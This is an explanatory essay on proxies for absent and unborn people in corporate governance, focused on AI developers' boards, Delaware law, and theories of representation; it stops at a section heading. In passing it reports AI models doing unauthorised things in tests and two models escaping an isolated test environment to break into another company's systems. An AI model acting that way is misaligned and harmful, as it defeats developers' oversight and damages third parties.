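# Proxy representation of absent and unborn people in corporate governance

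## Who the absent parties are and how a company decides

In corporate governance, proxy representation means that a person or body, called the proxy, speaks or decides inside a company for people who cannot do so themselves. These people, called absent parties, are affected by the company's decisions but have no means of taking part in them. They include people not yet born. Company lawyers also use "proxy" for someone who casts a shareholder's vote on that shareholder's instructions. Absent parties give no instructions, which causes much of the difficulty in representing them.

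Proxy representation is not new. Large German companies have had employee representatives on their supervisory boards for decades, and a charitable foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. The practice has drawn renewed attention because OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), have each given a separate body power over the board of directors to protect humanity's interests when they conflict with investors' returns.

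### Release now or wait three months

Suppose a company has trained a powerful AI model and must choose between releasing it now and testing it for three more months. In tests the model has sometimes done things nobody authorised, and a rival is close to releasing its own model. OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which a model that stays strictly within its authorisation may also give up too easily when a task gets difficult. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

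The people present for such a decision are typically the chief executive, the heads of research, safety and product, a lawyer, and someone who can estimate what the delay would cost. Some directors may join them or hear of the decision afterwards. The company pays nearly all of these people, and many own its shares.

The list of parties the decision affects is much longer. It includes customers and employees, but also a hospital whose computers an attacker might break into with the model's help, a patient whose treatment a more capable model might bring forward, a four-year-old in Jakarta, and people who will be born in 2060. Absent parties can lose from delay as well as from haste. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has warned its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. A proxy who always voted for delay would therefore not obviously serve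 the absent.

Most investors are also absent when a company makes decisions, but the law requires the company to inform them. Anthropic had to file a prospectus setting out what might go wrong before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The prospectus devoted 69,800 words to risks to investors, but Chakravorti's *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks* (2026) argues that it offered little on the risks to everyone else. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that Anthropic does acknowledge in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". That acknowledgment appears in a list of risks for investors to consider before buying the shares.

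### Which remedies the absent have

Most absent parties alive today are adults who do not work for the company, own its shares or use its products. They have remedies, but each is weak. They can refuse to buy from the company, which costs it little if they were never customers. They can buy shares, which give them votes in proportion to the money they invest. They can sue if they have standing, the legal right to bring a particular matter before a court. American federal courts generally require an injury that has happened or is about to happen, so lawsuits tend to come after the harm, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed the company's assets.

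Adults can also vote for lawmakers who regulate the company, but only in their own country, so a Californian has some say over a developer in San Francisco while an Indonesian has none. They can protest too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading to demand a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. Eleven days later, the company announced that it would delay training its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the protest played any part.

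California's 2025 law on large AI developers, SB 53, adds another channel by directing a state office to set up a way for the public to report serious safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional.

Young children and adults with conditions such as advanced dementia are in a different position. They are alive but cannot speak for themselves, so somebody else has to use the remedies for them. A parent can sue in a child's name, and a court can appoint a guardian to conduct the case. No one votes on a child's behalf, so a parent of four casts one ballot. The representative's interests may also conflict with the child's, as those of a parent with a large holding in the company might. Still, a child has a name and needs that others can observe, and will one day be old enough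 to object to what the adults did.

People not yet born have no money to withhold and no ballot, and they cannot join a crowd outside a headquarters. They cannot sue to stop the release of an AI model, because there is no plaintiff and no injury for a court to examine. Someone born in 2060 might conceivably sue over harm suffered then, but the suit would come decades after the decision, and the company may no longer exist. A sufficiently bad catastrophe would prevent the people with the greatest complaint from being born. Courts sometimes appoint a representative for unborn heirs in disputes over family trusts, but in such disputes a document identifies the heirs as a class ("my grandchildren") and there is specific property to protect. The release of an AI model involves neither. Any protection for the unborn must come from living people who act for them without having been asked, whether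 as voters, legislators or proxies inside the company.

### How a company decides

What a proxy inside a company can do depends on where it sits in the chain of authority. The rules that matter most here are those of Delaware, the state whose law governs Anthropic and a great many other large American companies. In outline:

1. Shareholders elect the directors, who together form the board.
2. The board holds the legal power to manage the company. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them.
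3. The chief executive and other managers run the daily work, and they control most of the information that reaches the board.

Shareholders are at the top of this chain, but their powers are limited. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove a director with or without cause. They cannot run the business themselves. *Chancery invalidates attempt of majority stockholder to appoint officers* (2015) describes a case in which a Delaware court refused to let a majority shareholder appoint the company's officers directly. A shareholder who wants the release postponed must therefore persuade the directors or replace them.

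Boards do not manage companies day to day either. Older American statutes, read literally, required them to, and in 1974 the lawyers responsible for a widely used model statute changed its wording so that others could manage a company "under the direction of" its board, according to a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Directors of a large company therefore depend on what managers tell them, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on that information in good faith. The State of Delaware's plain-language guide, *The Delaware Way*, adds that directors should read it critically, although courts step in only when directors have fallen drastically short of ordinary care. This matters for the release decision because a director who never hears that a test went badly has no reason to vote for three more months.

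Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit or for a set purpose. In an ordinary Delaware company, they owe it to the corporation and its shareholders. They can still choose to be cautious, since they may well conclude that a disaster would ruin the shareholders too, and a court will not second-guess that decision if they have no conflict of interest, inform themselves and act in good faith. The decision is harder to defend if they admit that waiting is bad for shareholders, even in the long run, and that they are doing it for strangers.

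Two legal devices reduce the control that money gives shareholders over this chain. One is the share class, a type of share with its own voting and economic rights. A Delaware company can give the holders of one class the right to elect particular directors, and then only those holders can remove these directors without cause. Voting rights can be completely separate from economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus mentioned above, describes one class that elects a majority of the board and has no claim on profits, and a single share of another class that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The shares on sale to the public have one vote each. Public shareholders therefore have votes but cannot outvote the founders who hold that single share, so the Los Angeles Times column slightly overstates the case when it concludes that they have no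 voice at all.

The other device is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines public benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The absent parties therefore appear, at least by description, among those whose interests directors must weigh.

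The affected people gain less from this than the word "must" suggests. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty, and only shareholders with a large enough stake may sue over how directors balance the interests. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it. In the example above, a board could meet that standard either by releasing the model now or by waiting three months. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its own rules require it. Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form "allows" a board to pursue all three aims, which seems more accurate than "must". A PBC protects directors who want to be cautious but does little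 to make other directors cautious.

### The decisions of a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its day. SB 53 sets the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control.

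Release is only one of the decisions that affect this risk, and it comes late. A proxy with authority only over releases would have no say in training, internal use, testing or security. By the time of release, the company has already decided to train the model, which fixes much of what it can do. Its staff have probably used the model internally, perhaps to help build the next one. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before putting a new model to that use, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Testing can itself do harm, as it did in the summer of 2026, when two OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numerical values that make it up, could run it without the developer's safeguards, even if the developer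 had never released it.

The company can also pause, and here the conflict with investors is clearest. Anthropic's delay moved the start of training from November 2026 to January 2027. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The three months in the example could therefore use up a leader's whole advantage. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but that is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, notes that a major index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy it.

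The newsletter's more serious complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, so outsiders cannot confirm the delay. This is a reason to have someone inside the company who is loyal to outsiders. Amodei gives another reason when he says that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts part of this but doubts that good operations and moderate caution will be enough. If that doubt is justified, a proxy will need the power to stop the work, because improving the company's procedures will not help much.

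### Advice, a vote and control

A proxy can have one of three levels of power. The first is the power to advise. An advisory council, which a company consults but need not obey, might recommend three more months of testing, and the chief executive could still release the model that week.

A proxy can take part in the board's decisions as a stakeholder director, a voting board member who represents a group other than the shareholders. This director can question managers, see the same information as the other directors and put a dissent on the record. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, so a company incorporated there cannot seat "future generations" on its board and needs a person to judge what those generations would want. One director among nine can lose every vote, although a company's charter may give some directors more votes than others.

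Control means the proxy can determine the outcome. It may have the power to choose and remove most of the board, as the Long-Term Benefit Trust does at Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation does at OpenAI, or to halt a particular release. Replacing directors can change a company's course over a year, but it is a poor way to stop a launch planned for next week.

A proxy's value to the people it represents depends on more than its level of power. How it is chosen matters, because a company that picks its own overseers can pick agreeable ones. It also matters whom the proxy answers to, because the unborn cannot dismiss a representative who neglects them, so someone else must be able to. Finally, the proxy must be able to prevail when waiting is expensive, which depends on its formal powers, whether it learns of a bad test result before the launch, and whether the people it overrules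 can replace it afterwards.

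## What it means to represent people who cannot appoint you

Political theorists disagree about whether anyone can represent people who do not exist yet. If no one can, a company that appoints a director to speak for future generations has not given them representation. Much of the debate starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which separates the different things people mean when they call someone a representative. A proxy for the unborn fits some of these meanings much better than others.

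### Four tests of a representative

Authorisation is how a representative gains the position. Voters authorise a member of parliament by electing them. People not yet born cannot elect a representative or consent to one that somebody else appoints. A parliament, a court or a company can still give a proxy an office, but the proxy's authority then comes from the appointer. If authorisation has to come from the people represented, a proxy for the unborn cannot be authorised.

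Accountability usually means that the represented can punish a representative who lets them down, but nobody born in 2060 can dismiss someone who served in 2026. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* also describes a weaker meaning. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes punishment from giving an account, which means explaining what one did and why. Her example is the published opinions of the US Supreme Court. A proxy can also publish reasons, which living readers can criticise at once and later generations can judge, though too late to change the decision.

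Resemblance means that the representative shares characteristics, interests or experiences with the represented. No one alive shares the experiences of people born in 2060, but some may come closer than others. Byskov and Hyams (2022), in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, argue that communities already harmed by climate change come closest, and that future people would therefore accept them as representatives if they could be asked. The theorist Dennis Thompson would choose ordinary citizens by lot, because they are more likely than members of a special commission to resemble the ordinary citizens of the future (reported in Zwarthoed 2018, *Political Representation of Future Generations*). A proxy can partly resemble future people, although the two proposals pick out different proxies. The climate argument is hard to apply to an AI company, since no community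 has yet lived through an AI catastrophe.

The last test is whether the representative acts for the represented, which Pitkin took to be the core of the idea. A representative must serve their interests and be responsive to their wishes. A proxy who argues for three more months of testing because it makes a disaster less likely may well be serving the interests of people born later. It is harder for the proxy to be responsive to their wishes. Pitkin, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that the represented be "conceived as capable of action and judgment" and that their wishes be "potentially there and potentially relevant". Future people will have wishes, but a proxy cannot consult them and they cannot object in time. Whether a proxy passes the test therefore depends on how broadly one reads "potentially".

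In Pitkin's account, the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke held that political representation is the representation of interests, which he treated as objective, impersonal and unattached. "The long-term benefit of humanity" is close to an interest of this kind. It belongs to nobody in particular, so no particular person can correct a proxy who misunderstands it.

### Delegates, experts, advocates and guardians

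A delegate carries out instructions. A union negotiator whose members have voted to refuse any pay rise below 4% is a delegate on that point, even if the negotiator thinks 3.5% is a good offer. A proxy for the unborn receives no instructions and must rely on judgment. Political theorists call this kind of representative a trustee, which here does not mean someone who holds property in a trust. Burke told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgment as well as his effort, but unlike the unborn, they could vote against him at the next election.

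An expert adviser reports what is likely to happen without speaking for anyone. A virologist hired to test whether a company's model helps people make a pathogen can deliver the results and leave, but a proxy has to use them to press for a decision. *Political Representation*, an article in the journal *Raisons politiques*, holds that someone who represents others in Pitkin's sense should never be an independent expert. A proxy for the unborn can easily end up acting as one, because there are no constituents to ask what they want.

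A self-appointed advocate takes up a cause without holding any office. *The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) gives the example of anti-globalisation demonstrators in Genoa who presented themselves to Western governments as representatives of the oppressed. The governments did not have to include them in any decision. A proxy has a recognised role in the decision, even if only to give advice, and an advocate can become a proxy by accepting such a role.

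The legal guardian of a child is the closest comparison. A guardian who conducts a four-year-old's lawsuit also acts without the child's authorisation, but the guardian can meet the child and the court can supervise the work. A proxy for the unborn speaks for people whose number and identity nobody knows. The decision may even affect who those people are. Zwarthoed notes that a large policy change alters when people conceive, and so which children are born. Future people will also disagree with each other, and *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, warns that interests are likely to conflict within any one generation.

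### The argument that no one can represent the unborn

The main objection to proxies for future people runs as follows:

1. A person represents a group only if its members authorised that person or can hold them to account.
2. People not yet born can neither authorise anyone nor hold anyone to account.
3. So no one represents people not yet born.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. It is hard to dispute that the unborn can do neither thing, at least while the decision is still open. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, draws a milder conclusion from the same difficulty, that the representation of future generations is likely to remain inadequate without accountability.

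The premise that representation requires authorisation or accountability is easier to attack. The four-year-old did not choose the guardian and cannot dismiss them, yet the guardian represents the child in court. A defender of the premise might answer that the child can complain after growing up, but adults with severe cognitive disabilities from birth also have guardians and may never be able to appoint or dismiss anyone. If the defender instead limits the premise to political representation, the argument shows only that no one represents the unborn as a member of parliament represents voters. It leaves open whether someone could represent them on a company's board.

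Könczöl (2013) argues in *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy* that future persons hold no actual rights or interests, which would leave a proxy with nothing to represent even if someone solved the problem of accountability. He would base institutions on living people's concern for those who come later. The usual answer is that future people will have interests once they exist and that decisions made now can damage them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Zwarthoed cites, held that neither their distance in time nor our ignorance of who they will be changes this.

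### Whether acceptance by an audience is enough

The political scientist Andrew Rehfeld proposed in 2006 that someone becomes a representative when the relevant audience accepts them as standing in for a group to perform a particular function. The group need not agree. An ambassador appointed by a dictator represents the country at the United Nations because other governments accept the ambassador as its representative. By the same reasoning, a proxy represents future people in a legislature if the legislature recognises the proxy in that role.

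If Rehfeld is right, the objection fails, because authorisation by the represented was never necessary. But a company's board could then create a representative of the unborn just by treating somebody as one, even if that person was lazy, ignorant or loyal only to the chief executive. Rehfeld explains how someone comes to hold the role but leaves open whether they deserve it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that his account allows for undemocratic representation.

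Michael Saward analyses representation through the claims people make about who represents whom. In his scheme, a maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is related to a referent. For example, Anthropic (the maker) presents the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the subject) as standing for humanity's long-term interests (the object). The referent is the actual people, living and unborn, and the audience includes investors, regulators and the public. Saward insists on the difference between object and referent, because a politician's picture of the voters is not the voters themselves.

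Saward argues that no one ever fully achieves representation, because people can always contest a claim to represent them. Elected members of parliament and proxies both make such claims, which may be good or bad, so election doesn't sharply separate those who represent people from those who don't. But unborn people can't dispute a proxy's claim the way the public can dispute a politician's. Saward warns that claims to speak for people can silence them, and people who cannot answer are especially exposed to this.

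In his later *Making Representations*, Saward ties the democratic legitimacy of a claim to its acceptance by "an appropriate constituency". If that constituency is the unborn, no claim about them can be legitimate, because they cannot accept it. If living people judge on their behalf, the claim's legitimacy depends on acceptance by the living. Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, points to a general problem, which is that unelected representatives who create their own constituency escape the checks that elections are supposed to provide. Saward's scheme is therefore more useful for examining a company's claim to speak for humanity than for defending it.

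### Whether acting for someone's interests is enough

Other accounts of representation require only that the people represented have interests and that the representative serve them. These accounts fit the guardian of a child, and they give a reason to prefer a conscientious proxy to a lazy one. Their weakness is that the people represented cannot report a failure.

Mansbridge's work suggests a partial remedy. She contrasts a sanction model, in which constituents monitor representatives and punish them, with a selection model, in which they carefully choose someone who already wants what they want. Zwarthoed applies the selection model to future people and compares it with how we choose judges and nannies. Parents cannot watch a nanny all day, so they check references beforehand. The comparison helps, but parents can also dismiss a nanny whom the baby plainly dislikes, and Mansbridge keeps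 some sanctions in the background. Living people would have to both select and dismiss representatives for the unborn.

That invites an objection from the philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen, which Zwarthoed also reports. If living people do not care enough about future generations, we cannot trust them to choose or serve as proxies, and if they do care enough, proxies are unnecessary. Zwarthoed replies that having representatives present may change what living people care about. A simpler reply is that people can care about the future when they are not under pressure and forget it when a rival is about to launch, so it can make sense to appoint someone in advance to keep the future in mind.

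The argument from authorisation proves that a proxy cannot claim the consent of the unborn, but it does not prove that they must go without representatives. Any authority the proxy has must come from the living people who made the appointment and from their reasons for making it.

### The case for and against giving future people a say

Zwarthoed distinguishes two reasons for representing future people. One is that representatives may help to secure justice, meaning a fair distribution of benefits and burdens between generations. The other is the democratic principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. An advisory commission is enough for justice whenever it achieves the same result as a vote, but the democratic principle entitles future people to a share of power whatever the result. The size of that share is hard to settle, because future people may greatly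 outnumber the living and, with one vote each, could outvote everyone alive today.

Andrew Dobson proposed in 1996 that legislatures reserve seats for representatives of future people. According to Zwarthoed, Dobson would have drawn both the candidates and the voters for these seats from people strongly committed to environmental sustainability, and considered taking away these voters' ordinary vote so that no one would vote twice. The representatives would have the same power to make laws as other members. The proposal is attractive because voters chosen for their concern about the future are likely to pick representatives who share it.

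Kristian Skagen Ekeli objected that environmentalists are too narrow a group to decide what future people need. His 2005 proposal would give every citizen a second vote, for parties formed specifically to protect future generations. These parties would hold perhaps 5% of the seats, and a qualified majority of their members could delay a harmful law for two years or until the next election. Ekeli hoped that legislators would start to consider the future if they had to justify themselves to these representatives. Courts would enforce a ban on existing parties, company lobbies and trade unions setting up such parties. The plan would give judges a lot of power over who may speak for the future, and selfish voters could still choose whichever of these parties asked least of them.

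In Anja Karnein's model of surrogate representation, a representative shows through personal characteristics or stated positions that they are suited to represent a particular group, so the unborn don't need to elect anyone. Karnein also argues that public deliberation exposes living citizens to different perspectives, which helps them imagine what future people's interests might be. But the living decide who counts as suited, and they may prefer a surrogate who demands little of them.

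Ludvig Beckman doubts that democracy requires representing future people. In a 2013 argument that Zwarthoed summarises, he counts people as "affected" by a decision if it fixes their legal rights and duties. Today's laws do not fix the rights and duties of future people, because each generation can change the laws it inherits. In *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (2023), he likewise denies that democratic legitimacy always requires including future generations.

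Future people can repeal a statute, but they cannot bring back an extinct species or retrieve model weights that thieves copied decades earlier. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, responds that imposing burdens on people is different from governing them, and argues that the living are unlikely ever to have authority over the unborn in the relevant sense. He also doubts that a representative always needs authorisation to be legitimate. His arguments weaken both the democratic argument for proxies and the main objection to them, but do not affect the argument from justice.

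### What governments have built

Several governments have already created proxies, though theorists still disagree about them. In *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, Rose (2024) searched for them in the 84 countries and territories that Freedom House rated as free. Building on Rehfeld, Rose defines a formal institutional proxy as a staffed public office or body with regular access to government or parliament, whose function is to bring the "construed" interests of future generations into decisions across policy areas. The interests are "construed" because the proxy cannot consult future people and has to interpret their interests itself. The proxy must also give future people at least as much weight as all its other constituents combined.

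Rose found 25 such proxies in 17 countries. The oldest dated from 1993, and 16 still existed in 2022. He sorted them by who sits on them.

| Type | Members | Found | Still existing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guardian | Experts, usually barred from other political office | 9 | 4 | Future Generations Commissioner for Wales |
| Internal advisory or coordinating body | Members of parliament or officials | 6 | 4 | Finland's Committee for the Future |
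| Stakeholder council | Businesses, unions, environmental groups, academics and others | 10 | 8 | Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development |

Nearly all of the 25 proxies could give advice and make recommendations. Only four had what Rose calls hard power, the means to force officials to deal with future people's interests. Examples are a right to go to court, a veto that delays a law, and a recommendation that the government must either follow or answer in writing. Only Israel's commissioner had access to the stage at which a law is adopted. Israel's commissioner and Hungary's ombudsman had the greatest formal powers of the 25, and neither office still exists.

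These findings cover only formal powers. Rose did not measure how often officials changed a decision because of a proxy, and a commissioner with a weak mandate but good connections may achieve more than one would expect from the count. Still, the findings give little reason to assume that a body named after future generations can block decisions.

### When a company makes the appointment

Rose's definition requires access to government or parliament, so it leaves out proxies inside companies. Replacing the legislature with the board in that definition gives a demanding standard for them. An ordinary director of a public benefit corporation would not meet it, because the law does not require directors to give future people the same weight as everyone else.

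A parliament that creates a commissioner answers to voters, who include many of the parents of the next generation, whereas a company's founders and directors answer mainly to shareholders, and the proxy may have to cost those shareholders money. Their acceptance can put a proxy in office, as Rehfeld's account implies, but it is poor evidence that the proxy serves anyone else.

Accountability to third parties also becomes harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven ways to constrain unelected international actors, including through courts, funders, markets, peers and public reputation. Inside a company, pressure from funders and markets comes mostly from investors, so the strongest of these constraints may lead the proxy to favour the people it is supposed to check.

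Representing future people is in one respect easier to justify in a company than in a parliament. Reserving parliamentary seats for them dilutes the votes of living citizens, who have an equal right to govern themselves. Shareholders have votes because they bought shares, and investors who know the proxy's powers beforehand can decide whether to buy on those terms.

Companies cannot rely as heavily on the argument that the people they represent are impossible to consult, because many of the people a frontier AI developer might harm are living adults in other countries. If somebody paid for the consultation, these adults could help choose a proxy, or at least say whether they accept one. A company that claims to represent all of humanity without asking any of them needs a reason for choosing not to ask, which it would not need for the unborn.

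The argument from justice applies to companies more readily than the argument from democracy, since a company can do great harm to people it does not govern. Under the argument from justice, a proxy is worth having only if it leads to better decisions for the absent. An advisory council would be enough if the company reliably took its advice, but a company that ignored good advice whenever it conflicted with a launch would need a proxy with the power to stop the launch.

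## How a proxy can judge what absent and unborn people need

A proxy who cannot ask people what they want needs another basis for deciding. Guardians of patients who cannot choose their own treatment have the same difficulty, and the law offers them two standards. Under substituted judgment, the guardian tries to reconstruct the decision the patient would have made if able. Under best interests, the guardian chooses what would in general be good for the patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the usual order is to follow the patient's advance instructions if there are any, otherwise to reconstruct a decision from the patient's past choices and values, and to turn to best interests only when neither is possible.

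### Why substituted judgment fails for the unborn

New York's highest court compared two patients in *Eichner v. Dillon* (1981). One of them, Joseph Fox, was an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order who suffered severe brain damage during an operation and never regained consciousness. He had said at least twice that he would not want a respirator to keep him alive in such a state, and the court held that his statements were decisive.

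John Storar was 52, had a mental age of about 18 months and was dying of bladder cancer. His mother wanted to stop his blood transfusions. He disliked them, and she believed he would have refused them. One expert witness compared asking what he would have decided to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" The court rejected her request because he had never been able to make a reasoned decision about treatment, so nobody could know what he would have decided.

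People not yet born have made no choices either. Unlike Storar, they will have wishes one day, so a proxy might try to predict them. But the company's decision may shape those wishes. People who grow up relying on AI for every important choice may approve of the arrangement, while people who grow up without it may be horrified by the idea. A proxy who went by predicted approval could justify almost any change that was thorough enough to shape the wishes of the people who inherited it.

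Some courts disagree with New York's. The Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Medical Treatment Decisions for Children in DCF Custody* summarises a 1977 case in which the highest court in Massachusetts required substituted judgment for an elderly man with a profound intellectual disability and terminal leukaemia. Andersson, a philosopher at the University of Tromsø, argues that substituted judgment can apply even to patients who have never been conscious. But without evidence of what a particular patient values, a judge can rely on little except what most people would want, and the result is hard to distinguish from a best-interests decision.

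Young children fall somewhere in between. A four-year-old who loves painting already cares about something, and a guardian can take that into account. A proxy for all the world's four-year-olds cannot know each child this well, so it will mostly have to rely on what is good for children generally.

### What best interests can establish

The best-interests standard traditionally covers general goods such as freedom from pain, comfort, and the recovery or development of physical and mental abilities. New York later wrote a version of it into a statute, which the Broome County Surrogate's Court set out in *Matter of Baby Boy W* (2004). A guardian deciding whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment must consider factors including the person's dignity, health and relief from suffering. The guardian may not base the decision on the finances of the guardian, the health care provider or anyone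 else. A company that copied the rule on finances would forbid its proxy to consider what a delay costs investors.

The baby in that case was terminally ill and on a ventilator, and the court gave his grandmother the power to end treatment, so the best-interests standard does not always favour survival. But it nearly always does for people who can expect a life worth living, and a proxy can say this without knowing anything else about them. A monk and a racing driver born in 2060 will want different lives, but both will need to be alive, reasonably healthy and free to choose. That freedom protects them if the proxy has guessed wrong about everything else.

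English courts already apply a version of this standard to the unborn. Under the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*, a court can approve changes to a trust on behalf of "any person unborn", but only if the changes benefit that person. In *Duke of Somerset v Others Duchess of Somerset Seymour Fitzgerald Eidinow* (2019), the court approved changes to a family settlement after finding that the changes as a whole benefited the unborn beneficiaries. Trust cases usually concern money and property, which make benefits fairly easy to compare. Releasing an AI model early, however, might both improve health and reduce the chance of survival, and the best-interests standard provides no rule for weighing one against the other.

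### The non-identity problem

Even a proxy who knows what would be good for people in 2060 may be unable to say whom a decision benefits. A large decision changes when people conceive, and a different egg and sperm produce a different person. If an important technology were delayed by a year, the people alive a few decades later would largely be different individuals from those who would have lived without the delay.

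The philosopher Derek Parfit showed why this matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes his example of a community that uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. But the people who live in the worse period would never have existed if the community had chosen conservation, and their lives are still worth living. A hasty AI release has the same structure if it leaves the world poorer or more dangerous:

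1. A decision is wrong only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist.
2. The people born long after a hasty release would not have existed if the company had waited.
3. If their lives are worth living, the release was not bad for them.
4. So the release did them no wrong, however much better off other people would have been in their place.

Most philosophers find the conclusion hard to believe, but they disagree about where the argument fails. Their replies support different claims, so the choice between them matters to a proxy.

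Some accept the conclusion, including David Boonin, who suggests that it seems wrong only because we confuse these unusual cases with ordinary ones, in which a low quality of life does mean that somebody has been made worse off. On this view, a proxy can still object on behalf of people alive today and others whose existence does not depend on the decision, but not on behalf of most people born decades later. The drawback is that a company escapes blame for damage to distant generations simply because its decision also changed who was conceived.

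Others reject the idea that a wrong must be bad for someone in particular. The simplest such view, total utilitarianism, ranks futures by how much wellbeing they contain, whoever enjoys it. A proxy can then say that waiting leads to a better future without saying that it is better for anyone in particular. But total utilitarianism also ranks an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one whose members all live very well, if the enormous population has more wellbeing in total. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Ranking futures by average wellbeing avoids it, but implies that it can be wrong to have a very happy child merely because everyone else is even happier.

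Parfit later proposed that an outcome can be better in two ways, by benefiting people more in total or by benefiting each person more. A proxy who accepted this could appeal to both but would have to decide how to balance them. The encyclopedia objects that mixed views like this do not yet specify the balance, so nobody can test them properly.

A different reply gives future people rights. David Velleman argues that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances, even if the child is later glad to be alive. Under a related proposal, bringing someone into a life below a normal threshold of quality counts as harm. Either view would let a proxy demand a minimum standard for whoever is alive in 2060. Parfit replied that people who don't regret their existence may in effect waive such a right. It is also unclear where the minimum should lie.

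The reply that best fits how proxies receive their mandates compares how people who fit a given description would fare under each choice. "The people born in 2060" can refer to one set of individuals if the company releases now and another if it waits, but we can still ask in which case the people born in 2060 do better. The trust law mentioned above works in much the same way, since it protects unborn beneficiaries, whoever they turn out to be. Parfit thought that no familiar moral principle leads from this comparison to the conclusion that a choice is wrong. That is a fair objection to the reply as moral theory, but it matters less to a proxy whose job is to look after whoever fits the description.

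Neither rights nor descriptions help much with extinction, because afterwards nobody is left to fall below the minimum or fit the description. To count the loss of future lives, a proxy has to hold that it is good for happy people to come into existence. The philosopher Jan Narveson denied this when he wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Even a proxy appointed to represent future generations would, if they agreed with him, oppose extinction only for the sake of people already alive.

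### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company can delay a release by one year. The delay would reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. It would also postpone new medical treatments, and 5 million people would die as a result. The expected number of lives the delay saves is the number of people who count multiplied by the reduction in risk. The break-even reduction in risk is 5 million divided by the number of people who count.

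| Who counts | Expected lives saved by the delay | Lives lost | The proxy's answer | Break-even reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion living people | 1.6 million | 5 million | Release | 0.0625 percentage points |
| The living and 100 billion future people | 21.6 million | 5 million | Delay | About 0.0046 percentage points |

The two proxies agree on every fact but disagree about the decision because they count different people. They would reach the same decision if the risk reduction were above 0.0625 points or below 0.0046. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify more spending on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to the distant future. In the example, the same kind of analysis would justify any delay that reduced the risk by more than 0.0625 points.

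They also warn that a prominent argument based on the distant future goes too far, because it supports extreme sacrifices by people alive now. In the example, if there are 100 trillion future people instead of 100 billion, the break-even point falls to about 0.000005 percentage points, so a proxy could demand another year's delay for almost any improvement in safety.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

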